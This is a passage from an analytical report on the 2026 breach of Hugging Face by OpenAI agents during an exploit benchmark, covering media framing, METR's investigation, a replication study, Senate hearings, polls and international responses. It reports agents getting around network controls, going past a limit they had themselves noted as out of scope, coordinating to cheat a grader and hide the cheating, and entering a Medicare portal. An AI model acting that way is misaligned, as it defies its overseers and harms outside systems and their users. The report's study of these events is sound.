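The tone of OpenAI's announcement gave critics some grounds for suspicion. The announcement included a chart of how well recent models perform at hacking, an invitation to security teams to apply for access to OpenAI's models, and a friendly quotation from the head of Hugging Face, the company those models had attacked. Marcus Hutchins, a cybersecurity expert quoted by The National (2026), said that if he had committed a computer crime, "my press release would have been written by lawyers, not my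 marketing team".

Hugging Face's own account is the best evidence against any suggestion that the event itself was a stunt. The company described the intrusion before it knew whose AI was responsible. Its staff had a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions, had rebuilt the compromised machines and were working with outside forensic specialists. In the earlier invented example about false alarms, independent confirmation of this kind did the most to restore belief.

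Hugging Face did have an argument to promote. When its staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, the providers' safeguards, which couldn't distinguish defenders from attackers, blocked them. The staff used an open Chinese model instead, and the company's chief executive, Clem Delangue, cited the incident as an argument for open AI. Thickstun drew the same lesson. But inventing a break-in to its own servers to make that argument would be damaging, particularly for a company that asks customers to trust it with their data.

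The comparison with GPT-2 is also weaker than it looks, because outsiders in 2026 had evidence from another company of what models had done. In 2019 they had only OpenAI's opinion of how people might use the model. The fact that an investment came five months after the GPT-2 announcement does not show that the announcement caused it. On July 28 OpenAI added that the more capable of the two models was a research prototype it had never intended to release. That makes the breach a poor advertisement for a forthcoming product, although OpenAI had called the model "pre-release" a week earlier.

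OpenAI then became less forthcoming, which would be odd if it were seeking publicity. Fortune (2026) reported that its president, Greg Brockman, had dodged journalists' questions at a round table two days after the admission. In September, Collins (2026) reported in TechRadar, in *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks*, that the company had not promptly disclosed a related incident. On September 25 the AI critic Gary Marcus complained that OpenAI had delayed throughout. In *OpenAI’s security fiasco explodes*, Marcus (2026) objected that the company described attacks as "interactions" and gave the scale of the problem only in an accompanying report, where it said it had notified "dozens of third parties".

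Thickstun thought OpenAI was exaggerating the danger, and Marcus thought it was disclosing too little. Both could be right, because a company can present one dramatic failure as proof of its power while hoping that nobody asks about others. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* acknowledges that OpenAI might benefit from presenting a failure this way, but its author, whose fiancé works at a rival company, doubts that the benefit would outweigh the damage from admitting that OpenAI couldn't control its model. The charge that OpenAI was marketing itself is a reasonable criticism of how it wrote about the breach, but it doesn't explain why Hugging Face found an intruder.

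### "Rogue" and the people responsible

A larger group of critics accepted the breach and objected to the word "rogue". In Cybernetic Forests' *Models Don't Go Rogue*, published after the August reports, Eryk Salvaggio argued that the word hides decisions made by people at OpenAI, who turned off the models' safeguards, gave them impossible tasks with no way to quit, and left them a route to the internet through the package system. He considered the models less rogue than "off leash", and argued that a company that trains a system to find weaknesses should expect it to find them and prepare for that.

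Others thought the word served OpenAI's interests. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, called it a convenient framing that absolved the company of responsibility while making its models look extremely powerful. Miers (2026) compared the real story to making your Wi-Fi password "wifi", and thought companies would prefer people to believe in rogue AI. On September 11 the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, a magazine about threats to human survival, published an analysis that blamed human decisions for the breach (Higgins, 2026, *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*).

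OpenAI's own findings support much of this criticism. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the breach. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Some of Salvaggio's claims are too strong, since a task that no model has solved may still have a solution, and OpenAI had turned off only certain safeguards. OpenAI also monitored the test, although he wrote that it didn't. Its monitoring raised an alert in June, and the staff on call let the run continue, which arguably makes the company look worse.

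METR could not settle how negligent OpenAI had been, because the two organisations had agreed that the investigation would not assess how effective OpenAI's safeguards or OpenAI's own inquiry were. OpenAI also chose the dates and could remove information that wasn't public. METR accepted no payment, though it used free access to OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. Its investigators acknowledged that they knew the report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this had affected some decisions about the text. Higgins was right to draw attention to the narrow scope, but it matters more for judging OpenAI than for establishing what the agents did, because METR had the transcripts for that.

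Those transcripts count against a stronger claim, that the agents were only following instructions. A columnist for TechCentral.ie wrote that the model "did as it was told". Higgins (2026) argued in *There are no “rogue” AI agents* that OpenAI didn't appear to have restricted its agents from hacking outside servers. But OpenAI's network controls had blocked one agent from reaching the internet before it found a way around them. METR also found that agents recognised the attack as out of scope. One wrote that it was "outside intended scope", but that it should continue because the task was impossible and its peers were taking part. Salvaggio himself quotes this passage. OpenAI describes another agent that paused to consider whether to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. A different agent then posted "GO" on the board and set a six-minute deadline.

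An agent can write such a sentence without understanding a rule as a person would. The system generated the objection and the attack went ahead anyway, which is what matters for the question of control. Marius Hobbhahn, head of Apollo Research, told Scientific American that the system was rogue in the sense that a request to solve a task "turned into something that was clearly unintended".

Salvaggio made a more useful point about the figure of 1,200 agents, which suggests a crowd of independent minds. About 95 percent of the agents involved were copies of one model. He wrote that running a thousand copies can give a thousand chances to catch a mistake, or can repeat the same mistake a thousand times. METR found that over 90 percent of the agents active on the board joined the attack, which looks like a repeated mistake. If so, his description makes the agents sound less like conspirators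 but not much less dangerous.

An experiment published in November helps to separate the part played by a model from the part played by its surroundings. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, developed a system called ROGUE-AI to rebuild reported incidents in which AI agents had caused harm. For each incident, the system builds two offline versions of the situation, which differ only in the hazard that the report blames. In one real case, a coding agent had deleted a company's live database. The replication asks agents to fix a bug in software whose tests use the live database, while in the control version the tests use a temporary one. The researchers then ran agents built on five current models in both versions and calculated

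effect of the hazard = rate of harm with the hazard − rate of harm without it.

Wang and colleagues built 108 replications of 96 incidents and reproduced the reported harm in 89 percent of them. Depending on the model, agents made the reported mistake in 18 to 33 percent of runs with the hazard and in at most 1 percent without it. Removing the hazard, which is a job for people, prevented almost all the harm. But most runs with the hazard ended safely, so the outcome also depended on what the model did.

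The experiment supports Salvaggio's emphasis on the arrangements people make, but most of its incidents were simpler than the Hugging Face breach. Of the 72 that caused real-world harm, 62 involved no attacker, and the agents carried out their assigned task but missed an ordinary hazard. Many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face, however, had recognised a limit and gone past it, which a better-labelled database would not have prevented. Platformer's author thought both halves of the argument could be true, since companies are responsible for their models but don't fully control them.

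### Agent "civilizations"

The most extravagant language came after METR and OpenAI had published their reports. According to Gizmodo's *Podcaster’s Viral Post About the Hugging Face Hack Sparks Debate*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel told the story as the rise and fall of three AI "civilizations" and named two of the agents Philip and Alexander, after the kings of Macedon. Higgins collected similar reactions. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network saw "a whole emergent AI society", and Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, wrote that agents had "selected a leader" and "had kamikaze agents".

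The neuroscientist Anil Seth objected that Patel's framing could distract attention from OpenAI's lax sandboxing. He also worried that people who read about agents in such human terms might conclude that the agents were conscious and deserved legal rights. Christian Catalini, an economist, argued that the model hadn't wanted to escape and that readers should look at the companies' incentives, since they are in a race where anything that slows them down, including security, puts them at a disadvantage. Higgins called the story of civilizations preposterous. In *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport observed that a swarm somehow sounds scarier than a single machine and gave what he considered a relatively mundane explanation.

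METR found that one agent was a prominent organiser, having taken over from the agent that started the board. It sent hundreds of assignments to other agents, which often passed on parts of the work. But METR estimates that it sent only about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. The founding agent had also designated it as a successor, so "selected a leader" suggests more of a collective choice than there was.

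The description of some agents as "kamikaze" also had some basis in fact. Agents on the board looked for others that had little computing budget left and urged them to run experiments that could help everyone else but would probably ruin their own chance of passing the test. Some of those agents crashed or ended their own runs. They gave up a score on an exercise, which is much less than "kamikaze" implies.

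The agents had rules for sharing equipment, with commands such as HOLD and VETO, but did not always follow them. One agent complained on the board that another group was blocking its work and had ignored requests to pause. OpenAI concluded that the swarm "was not a perfectly coherent intelligence". METR studied the main board over about five days, and in that time the agents never found the general method of fooling the grader that they were looking for.

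"Civilization" was therefore an overstatement. But Higgins understated what happened when he wrote that the agents had coordinated as OpenAI instructed them to, because OpenAI had intended them to work alone in this test. OpenAI thinks the coordination may have carried over from other training in which it had let agents work together, which would be an ordinary source for the behaviour.

Patel defended his language in an addendum. He wrote that he would not hesitate to call an alien species a civilization if it formed secret channels and hierarchies and sacrificed individuals for shared goals. He also noted that the agents called themselves a "collective". Their use of the word is weak evidence, because a language model gets its vocabulary from human writing. One Bluesky user told Platformer's author that the model had learned from "Reddit hacker stories and sci-fi". If so, some of the language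 that made the transcripts sound like science fiction may have come from science fiction. Platformer's author replied that people should worry more if stories about dangerous AI can help make it real. That is a fair point about the risk, but it doesn't make "civilization" a better description.

Patel's stronger argument was that the behaviour is very hard to explain without words such as "intention" and "collaboration". METR's investigators also wrote of what agents believed and what motivated them. Hou and colleagues found in an experiment that such humanlike wording made almost no difference to whom readers blamed, so the critics may have overestimated the harm it does. "Civilization" is different because, like "Skynet", it calls a whole story to mind. OpenAI also used vivid terms, writing of a "swarm" and an "ecosystem" and calling the incident a "warning shot".

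### What drew the charge of hype

Few of these critics denied that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. Wilkins reserved judgement, and some of the people who argued with Platformer's author on Bluesky treated the whole story as a sales pitch. Among the later writers, Higgins came closest to denying the break-in. In October, two months after METR's report, he put "hacking" in quotation marks and wrote that the agents had followed a logical pathway to an outside server. Thickstun, Salvaggio, Khlaaf and Seth accepted that the break-in had happened but disputed who had benefited from the story, who was to blame or how to describe it.

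The Skynet comparison doesn't seem to have provoked the charge of hype either. Thickstun's article appeared two days before the AP's and doesn't mention any film. Wilkins wrote a day after the AP article, but his examples of alarmism were CBS and NBC headlines with the phrases "very alarming" and "just the start". When Higgins surveyed the overheated reactions in October, he listed the civilizations, the society and the kamikazes, but not *The Terminator*.

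Some writers did ridicule the film imagery. The TechCentral.ie columnist mocked visions of apocalypse borrowed from *The Terminator*, and Miers contrasted the real lessons with a "rogue AI terminator situation". Bode, in *AI Doomsday Bullshit Is Getting Tired*, joked that the press had made the AI sound like a creature from the *Alien* films, but called the event itself "genuinely fascinating". In a separate essay, Newport quoted the AP's line about Cameron as an example of coverage that had unnerved people, alongside a Wall Street Journal phrase that mentions no film, "the stuff of cybersecurity nightmares". These writers treated film references as one sign of overexcitement among several, and none used them as a reason to doubt that the breach had occurred.

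"Rogue" and "civilization" drew more serious criticism, perhaps because readers could take them literally. Almost everyone knows that Skynet is fictional, but someone who reads that agents formed a civilization may reasonably think that investigators found one. Unlike a joke about James Cameron, these embellishments also gave critics a specific claim to disprove.

A comparison with fiction can even emphasise that an event is real. Tuquero (2026) began *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans* by saying that the attack sounded like something from a science-fiction film, then told readers it had actually happened that summer. Three years earlier, Tuquero, a fact-checker at PolitiFact, had investigated the false story of the Air Force drone.

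Wang and colleagues found that reports of misbehaving agents are more often wrong in their details than entirely false. Before building any replications, they compared 253 reported incidents with the most detailed sources available. They confirmed 168 as first recorded and another 76 after a correction, usually to a number, a date or the name of a model. Seven remained unconfirmed and two conflicted with their sources. In one of those two, a headline blamed an AI agent for deleting a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster's investigation found human error.

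The researchers verified 244 of the 253 incidents, or 96 percent, though nearly a third of the 244 needed a correction. They had screened the reports before checking them, and many came with a company's own account or a security advisory, so the figure can't be applied to every dramatic headline about AI. But it suggests that by 2026 a reader who dismissed a documented report because of the drone or Facebook's chatbots would usually have been wrong.

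## How governments and the public responded, July to December 2026

The US government began to respond on July 23, two days after OpenAI admitted that its models had broken into Hugging Face. A White House official said that Michael Kratsios, President Donald Trump's science adviser, had received a briefing and was monitoring the situation, according to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026). Members of Congress from both parties proposed new laws the same day. Over the next four months, senators questioned OpenAI and held a hearing, several governments signed a declaration, and Trump called the growing alarm about AI a hoax.

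### The first weeks

The Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran proposed the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let US officials order a company to shut down a model that endangered human life or the economy. The Department of Homeland Security could intervene in what the bill calls a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a model takes a risky action that its developer did not intend. The bill's definition is close to the one used in this report, and it would apply whether or not the model was conscious or hostile. Lieu described the bill's target more vividly on social media, as a model that had "gone rogue and escaped its guardrails".

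A second bill, from six House members of both parties, would require developers of the most powerful models to submit them for independent security audits. Senator Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, spoke to OpenAI employees about the breach and said it was "precisely why" government agencies needed to test models. He had proposed mandatory testing by the National Security Agency before OpenAI disclosed the breach.

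Hugging Face had reported the attack to law enforcement, but the FBI declined to comment, according to *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* (Combs, 2026).

On July 29, a reporter for the Daily Signal, a conservative news site, asked Trump in the Oval Office about new controls on AI. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, was in the room. Trump replied, "We're looking at controls" (Mitchell 2026, *Trump Reveals if He's Looking at AI Controls*). He then said that China had "virtually no controls" and that he didn't want to restrict American companies so much that the United States came second. He did not question the breach.

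Under a June executive order, the White House was already working on a voluntary framework for testing new models before release. It met AI companies on August 4, according to *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry 'unpredictable' governance* (Gioino, 2026) in Fortune. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) describes a meeting early that month, probably the same one, at which officials showed companies the final framework but did not let them scan or photograph it. The framework included no process for reporting incidents to the public, a large omission so soon after the breach, which the public had first heard about because Hugging Face chose to disclose it.

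### The senators' letters

Many more members of Congress spoke up in September, seven weeks after OpenAI disclosed the breach, partly because of the breach and partly because of a researcher's warning. On September 8 Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused the companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads work on alignment at Anthropic, agreed with him and put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, the warning drew 142 million views on X alone.

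By the next afternoon, Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, had described a "blind race to build a death machine first". Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican who had argued loudly for beating China, called the risks "dangerous and frightening" and said guardrails were needed. Lieu renewed his push for a kill switch.

Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican who chairs a Senate subcommittee on disaster management, opened an investigation of OpenAI that became public on September 10. He sent the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, 16 questions to answer by October 1 and requested a wide range of documents (Solender and Curi, 2026, in *Scoop*). He called it "reckless" that OpenAI had not done more once its researchers knew what the agents were doing, and he complained that the company had redacted important details from its report.

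In the letter, Hawley also objected that OpenAI had given the outside investigators too limited a view of what led to the attack and what followed, according to *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (Kapko, 2026). He asked what would happen if agents broke into banks, utilities or critical infrastructure, and who would be liable. He also cited warnings from Anthropic researchers that week, so the letter can't show whether he would have opened an investigation over the breach alone.

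On the same day, Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, asked Altman to give federal cybersecurity agencies immediate access to information about the safety of OpenAI's models. He too cited the Hugging Face attack, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026), an Associated Press report. Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, announced a bill that would ban superintelligent AI and pause the development of advanced AI until a federal regulator had set safety rules.

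OpenAI answered the senators by calling the breach "an important moment for AI safety" and pointing to its published report. The senators could therefore start from facts the company had already admitted, which was rarely possible when they discussed forecasts.

### The "Rogue AI" hearing

Hawley's subcommittee held its hearing, "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks", on September 30. Liu (2026) reports in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* that Hawley said Altman had declined an invitation to testify.

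METR's president, Chris Painter, testified to the senators about its findings. He said OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents, fewer than the "tens of thousands" in earlier accounts, and described the break-in as an offshoot of a more ambitious effort to cheat on the tests and hide the cheating.

Another witness, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, called the recent incidents "our warning shots". Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, asked him how long it would be before AI systems communicated in ways that people could no longer clearly interpret. "Minus 12 months," Hobbhahn replied, because researchers had already seen one OpenAI model reason in text that was only partly English. Kurt Gaudette of the industrial security company Dragos testified about a more ordinary attack, in which an AI system directed an attacker toward the controls of a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, and rapidly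 tried thousands of passwords. The attempt failed because the utility had changed its default login details.

Hawley called the agents "rogue" in the title of his hearing and in his letter, but he still wanted their maker to pay. "If you break it, you pay for it," he said. Critics of the word had argued that it moves blame from the company to the machine. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the subcommittee that existing laws on negligence, product liability and deceptive business practices might apply. Criminal law was harder to apply because it usually requires proof that a person intended the act. Ohm urged Congress to consider strict liability, under which a company pays for harm whether or not it was careless, for cases where agents injure someone or damage critical infrastructure.

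The day before the hearing, a group called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology had sued OpenAI in California under the state's law against unauthorised access to computers. The group asked the court to bar OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit" but acknowledged that the breach was serious.

The senators disagreed mainly about China. Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, said lawmakers were "between a rock and a hard place", because slowing down could put the United States at a disadvantage if China did not impose similar limits. Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, wanted stronger safeguards but no pause, since she did not expect China to pause. Gallego doubted that China, which severely restricts the internet and social media, would let rogue agents run loose in its economy.

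The three senators disagreed about how another government would behave, and the disagreement did not follow party lines. All three positions were consistent with believing the breach had happened. Ernst and Gallego could both be right, since China might strictly control its agents at home while continuing to make them more capable.

### Huang, Trump and "the robots"

The clearest use of "science fiction" to dismiss AI risk that summer came from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. In an interview published on July 23, he urged Washington not to base policy on scenarios that had not happened. He called the idea that AI would end humanity "complete nonsense" and described such a future as "science fiction", according to Axios' *Nvidia CEO to Washington* (2026). He was talking about extinction and mass unemployment and did not deny the breach. Nvidia sells the chips that AI companies need,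 so he had a commercial reason to oppose a slowdown.

Among officials, Trump came closest to dismissing such warnings as science fiction. On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down together and warned that within six to 12 months AI could coordinate swarms of agents powerful enough to take over the internet. Sam Altman and Elon Musk supported him. The next day, at his golf resort in Ireland, Trump said that "negative forces" were bringing up "things that won't happen". He accepted a need for some regulation but gave no specifics (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*).

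On September 14, Trump wrote on Truth Social of a "SICK conspiracy" and said that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, according to The New Daily's *Trump* (2026). He then phoned Huang, who was on stage at a conference in Los Angeles, and told the audience, "It's a hoax," adding that "the robots are not going to be taking over the world" (Garekar, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, 2026). A week later he again said that robots would not be attacking humans any time soon, according to Raw Story's *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings and vows to hit the gas* (2026).

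Trump responded to Amodei's warning about software agents on the internet by talking about robots. He named no film, but the image he rejected is familiar from *The Terminator* and easier to laugh at than Amodei's warning. In Geneva, Nils Melzer had used a picture from *Terminator 2* in a similar way. Trump may have been mocking the warning on purpose, or robots may simply be what he thinks of when he hears about dangerous AI. Either way, this is the best evidence from the period that science-fiction imagery can help an official dismiss a warning. However, the warning was a forecast, and Trump had shown no doubt about the breach in July.

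He also had reasons unrelated to robots. He said repeatedly, "Whoever wins AI, wins," and he questioned the motives of company leaders who asked for rules that he thought would bankrupt them. David Sacks, by then co-chairman of a White House advisory council, suspected they wanted rules to protect themselves from newer rivals, and told them they could slow down without anyone's permission. A person could hold all these views and still believe every detail of METR's report.

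The administration had also shown that it would restrict AI when it believed a danger was real. In June it had blocked two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for a couple of weeks, fearing that people could get around the models' safeguards against hacking. It used export control law because Congress had passed no law specific to AI safety. Trump's officials had taken this danger, misuse by people, seriously since the spring.

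Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, took a milder position than Trump. He wanted "some guardrails" so that AI "doesn't run away", and proposed a meeting of industry leaders, but he also wanted to keep America's lead and told people not to panic. Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, wanted decisive action to slow development, but like Johnson he gave no concrete steps. He also criticised Republican leaders for letting members go home for the rest of September.

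### When belief is not enough

Rivalry with China affects an official's decision differently from disbelief. In the earlier decision rule, an official weighs F, the cost of acting on a false report, against M, the cost of ignoring a true one. Someone who fears falling behind China expects a further cost, C, from any restriction, whether or not the report is true. If p is the probability that it is true, acting is the better choice when pM is greater than (1 − p)F + C, which rearranges to

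p > (F + C) / (F + M).

With F at 1 and M at 9, as before, the threshold is 10 percent if C is zero, 50 percent (5 / 10) if C is 4, and 100 percent if C is 9. At 100 percent, even an official who was certain of the breach would be indifferent about acting. If C is above 9, no amount of evidence about the breach would persuade the official to act, and neither would a more sober headline. Gallego's question mattered because evidence about China still might.

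C, like F, depends on which step the government takes. A letter or a hearing does little harm in the race with China, while a law that lets the government switch off a company's model could do far more. The kill switch was still a proposal in September.

### Australia and the Medicare portal

In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, but the government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The government was planning tougher rules by November, as the article's headline indicates.

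These two judgements are compatible. The intruder read little and broke nothing, but still entered a system that holds information about people's health care, and the government did not know for about three months. The breach was trivial compared with Skynet but serious by the standards a government expects a foreign company to meet, and the prime minister evidently judged it by those standards.

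The case also suggests that an official can justify a response without a catastrophe or a comparison with one. Here, an identified system in the official's own country had been entered without permission. But Australia had no leading AI company to hold back, so tougher rules would do it less harm in the race that worried Trump. Comparing the two governments therefore can't show how much the difference in evidence mattered.

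### What officials relied on

None of the officials who took action named a film in the remarks reporters quoted. They cited the victims, OpenAI's admissions, METR's count of the agents, the risk to banks and utilities, and the question of who would pay. Hawley also relied heavily on the insiders' warnings, which were forecasts but came from people who built the systems.

The senators' language was still dramatic. The title of a Senate hearing included the word "Rogue", and Murphy's phrase "death machine" sounded like science fiction. These phrases drew attention to the subject, and Hawley and his colleagues then asked for documents and sworn testimony. The senators used vivid and legal language before the same audience, whereas the campaigners in Geneva had kept them for different audiences.

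Senators from both parties took up the breach even though the AP's "Skynet Day" article had appeared in July. This is some evidence against a strong version of the discounting view, in which talk of Skynet makes a subject too embarrassing for officials to address. It doesn't show that the imagery helped, because the senators had a confirmed event, a victim and an outside investigation, which would probably have been enough to prompt them anyway.

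Public statements also leave out the officials who stayed silent, and someone who thought the subject sounded foolish would have had no reason to say so. Electoral pressure is another possible explanation for the statements officials did make. A senator who wrote to OpenAI in September may have been responding to voters as much as to METR, since the midterm elections were less than two months away and voters were already angry about data centres.

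### What the polls asked

Four national polls published between mid-September and early October asked Americans about the danger from AI. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) summarises one by Politico. Two others are *Will AI harm humans?* (CBS News, 2026) and *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026). *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (Associated Press, 2026) reports the fourth, by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC.

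| Poll | Published | Respondents | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politico | September 16 | More than 2,000 US adults | How likely it is that advanced AI could destroy humanity | About two thirds saw at least a "moderate" chance |
| CBS News | September 18 | Americans nationally | Whether AI models will act on their own to harm people | Most were worried |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | September 30 | US adults | Whether future AI systems could threaten human survival | 73 percent concerned: 38 percent very, 35 percent somewhat |
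| AP-NORC | October 8 | US adults | The speed of AI development | 64 percent "too fast", 27 percent "about right", 8 percent "too slow" |

The polls measured different things. A person can be "somewhat concerned" about a threat while thinking it very unlikely, so Quinnipiac's 73 percent doesn't mean that nearly three quarters of Americans expect a catastrophe. Politico's question comes closer to measuring perceived probability, and 17 percent of its respondents were "almost certain" that AI could wipe people out, while 22 percent saw a very small risk or none. AP-NORC's question was about speed, so its results could include people who worry only about their jobs.

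Few of these questions can be compared with an earlier poll. In March, 55 percent told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives, up 11 points from April 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). In September the figure was 53 percent, which Quinnipiac called little changed. The sharp rise on that question came before the breach, and neither the breach nor the insiders' warnings produced another. But few people would expect a break-in at an AI company to affect their daily lives, so worry about human survival may still have grown.

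In August, after the breach but before Coxon resigned, half of Americans surveyed said they were worried about AI and 30 percent said they were angry, according to Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge*. Anger had been at 19 percent in late 2024, but the breach may not explain the increase, since much else happened in those nearly two years, including the backlash against data centres.

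### Why the polls can't isolate the imagery

By the time the September polls appeared, Americans had heard about the breach, the reports on it, Coxon's resignation, Amodei's essay and, in most cases, Trump's reply. Some had also seen the comparisons with Skynet. Even if a pollster had put the same question about survival to similar samples in June and in late September, the difference would be at best

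change in worry = effect of the breach + effect of the insiders' warnings + effect of politicians' reactions + effect of the imagery.

The pollster would know only the total, so any value for the last term would fit if the other terms made up the difference. The effects can be added this way only if they don't depend on one another, but a reader may take Skynet more seriously after an Anthropic researcher has talked about extinction.

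Asking people whether they had seen the comparison wouldn't solve the problem either, because those who follow the news most closely would have seen more references to Skynet and more of the other coverage too. Researchers would have to choose at random who saw the imagery, and nobody has yet run that experiment.

Some of the answers bear indirectly on the imagery. In Quinnipiac's poll, 52 percent of respondents were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33 percent about autonomous AI agents harming it. One would expect the reverse if Skynet had dominated their thinking. But a third of the country is still a large group, and respondents had to choose between two dangers that many of them may fear equally.

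Ron Theusch, a truck driver from Minnesota, brought up *The Terminator* when AP reporters spoke to him about AI. "People relate to that," he said. But his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks, and he felt he could do nothing to control how AI would develop.

### Belief, trust and support for action

Politico's poll also came closer than the others to measuring belief. Only 26 percent thought that AI leaders were warning of existential risk as a marketing stunt. John Thickstun and others had made that charge against OpenAI in July, and by September it was a minority view, at least as applied to the industry's warnings in general. Because Politico asked about warnings, the poll doesn't show how many people believed the details of the breach.

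People could take the danger seriously without trusting the companies. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74 percent of respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45 percent who had none. Distrust can make people doubt a warning, but it can also make them more afraid of what those leaders are building.

Quinnipiac found that 86 percent of respondents favoured independent safety standards for AI companies even if the standards slowed development, while 9 percent opposed them. People were more divided over a complete halt. When Quinnipiac asked about pace, 30 percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47 percent preferred to slow down. In the Politico poll, 48 percent favoured a pause, including 58 percent of Kamala Harris's 2024 voters and 44 percent of Trump's. CBS News likewise reported that Americans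 wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

Public disbelief or ridicule therefore can't easily explain Congress's inaction. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and nearly as many said the same about protecting workers. Slightly fewer than half said it about competing with China, the officials' main worry, though Republicans were more likely to say so. Two thirds disapproved of how Trump was handling AI.

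Respondents can tell a pollster they favour safety standards without having to act on that view, and most of them may not base their vote on it. A legislator who expected to lose more from the AI industry's opposition than from voters' disappointment could therefore decide not to act, even after reading these polls.

### The Paris Call and the United Nations

On November 9, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed a voluntary declaration called the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026).

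The promise to share alerts addressed a real failure. OpenAI had taken days to link its own agents to the attack on Hugging Face, and Australia had waited months to hear about the Medicare breach. Whether the promise will help depends on which incidents companies count as serious. OpenAI could have argued that the Medicare breach did not qualify because its direct effects were minor.

The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. American officials had talked about China all autumn, mostly as a competitor whose behaviour they had to guess. Xi Jinping, the Chinese president, was due to meet Trump at the White House in late September, and Superville and Tang expected AI to come up. Coxon had urged the two countries to slow down together, saying that people in China working on the same technology should reach the same conclusion. Trump said China had virtually no controls, but Garekar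 reported that it was pursuing its own system of AI governance.

On November 23, two weeks after the Paris Call, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). The proposal covered a broader subject than the talks on autonomous weapons and required governments to move much faster than they had in those talks.

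By early December 2026, no binding international commitment had followed. Before the breach, voters in the United States had been almost evenly divided on whether the country should coordinate AI regulation with others. In a May Fox News survey of 1,002 registered voters, 51 percent favored coordination and 49 percent wanted the country to act independently. About six in ten Democrats favored coordination, while a similar share of Republicans preferred to act alone.
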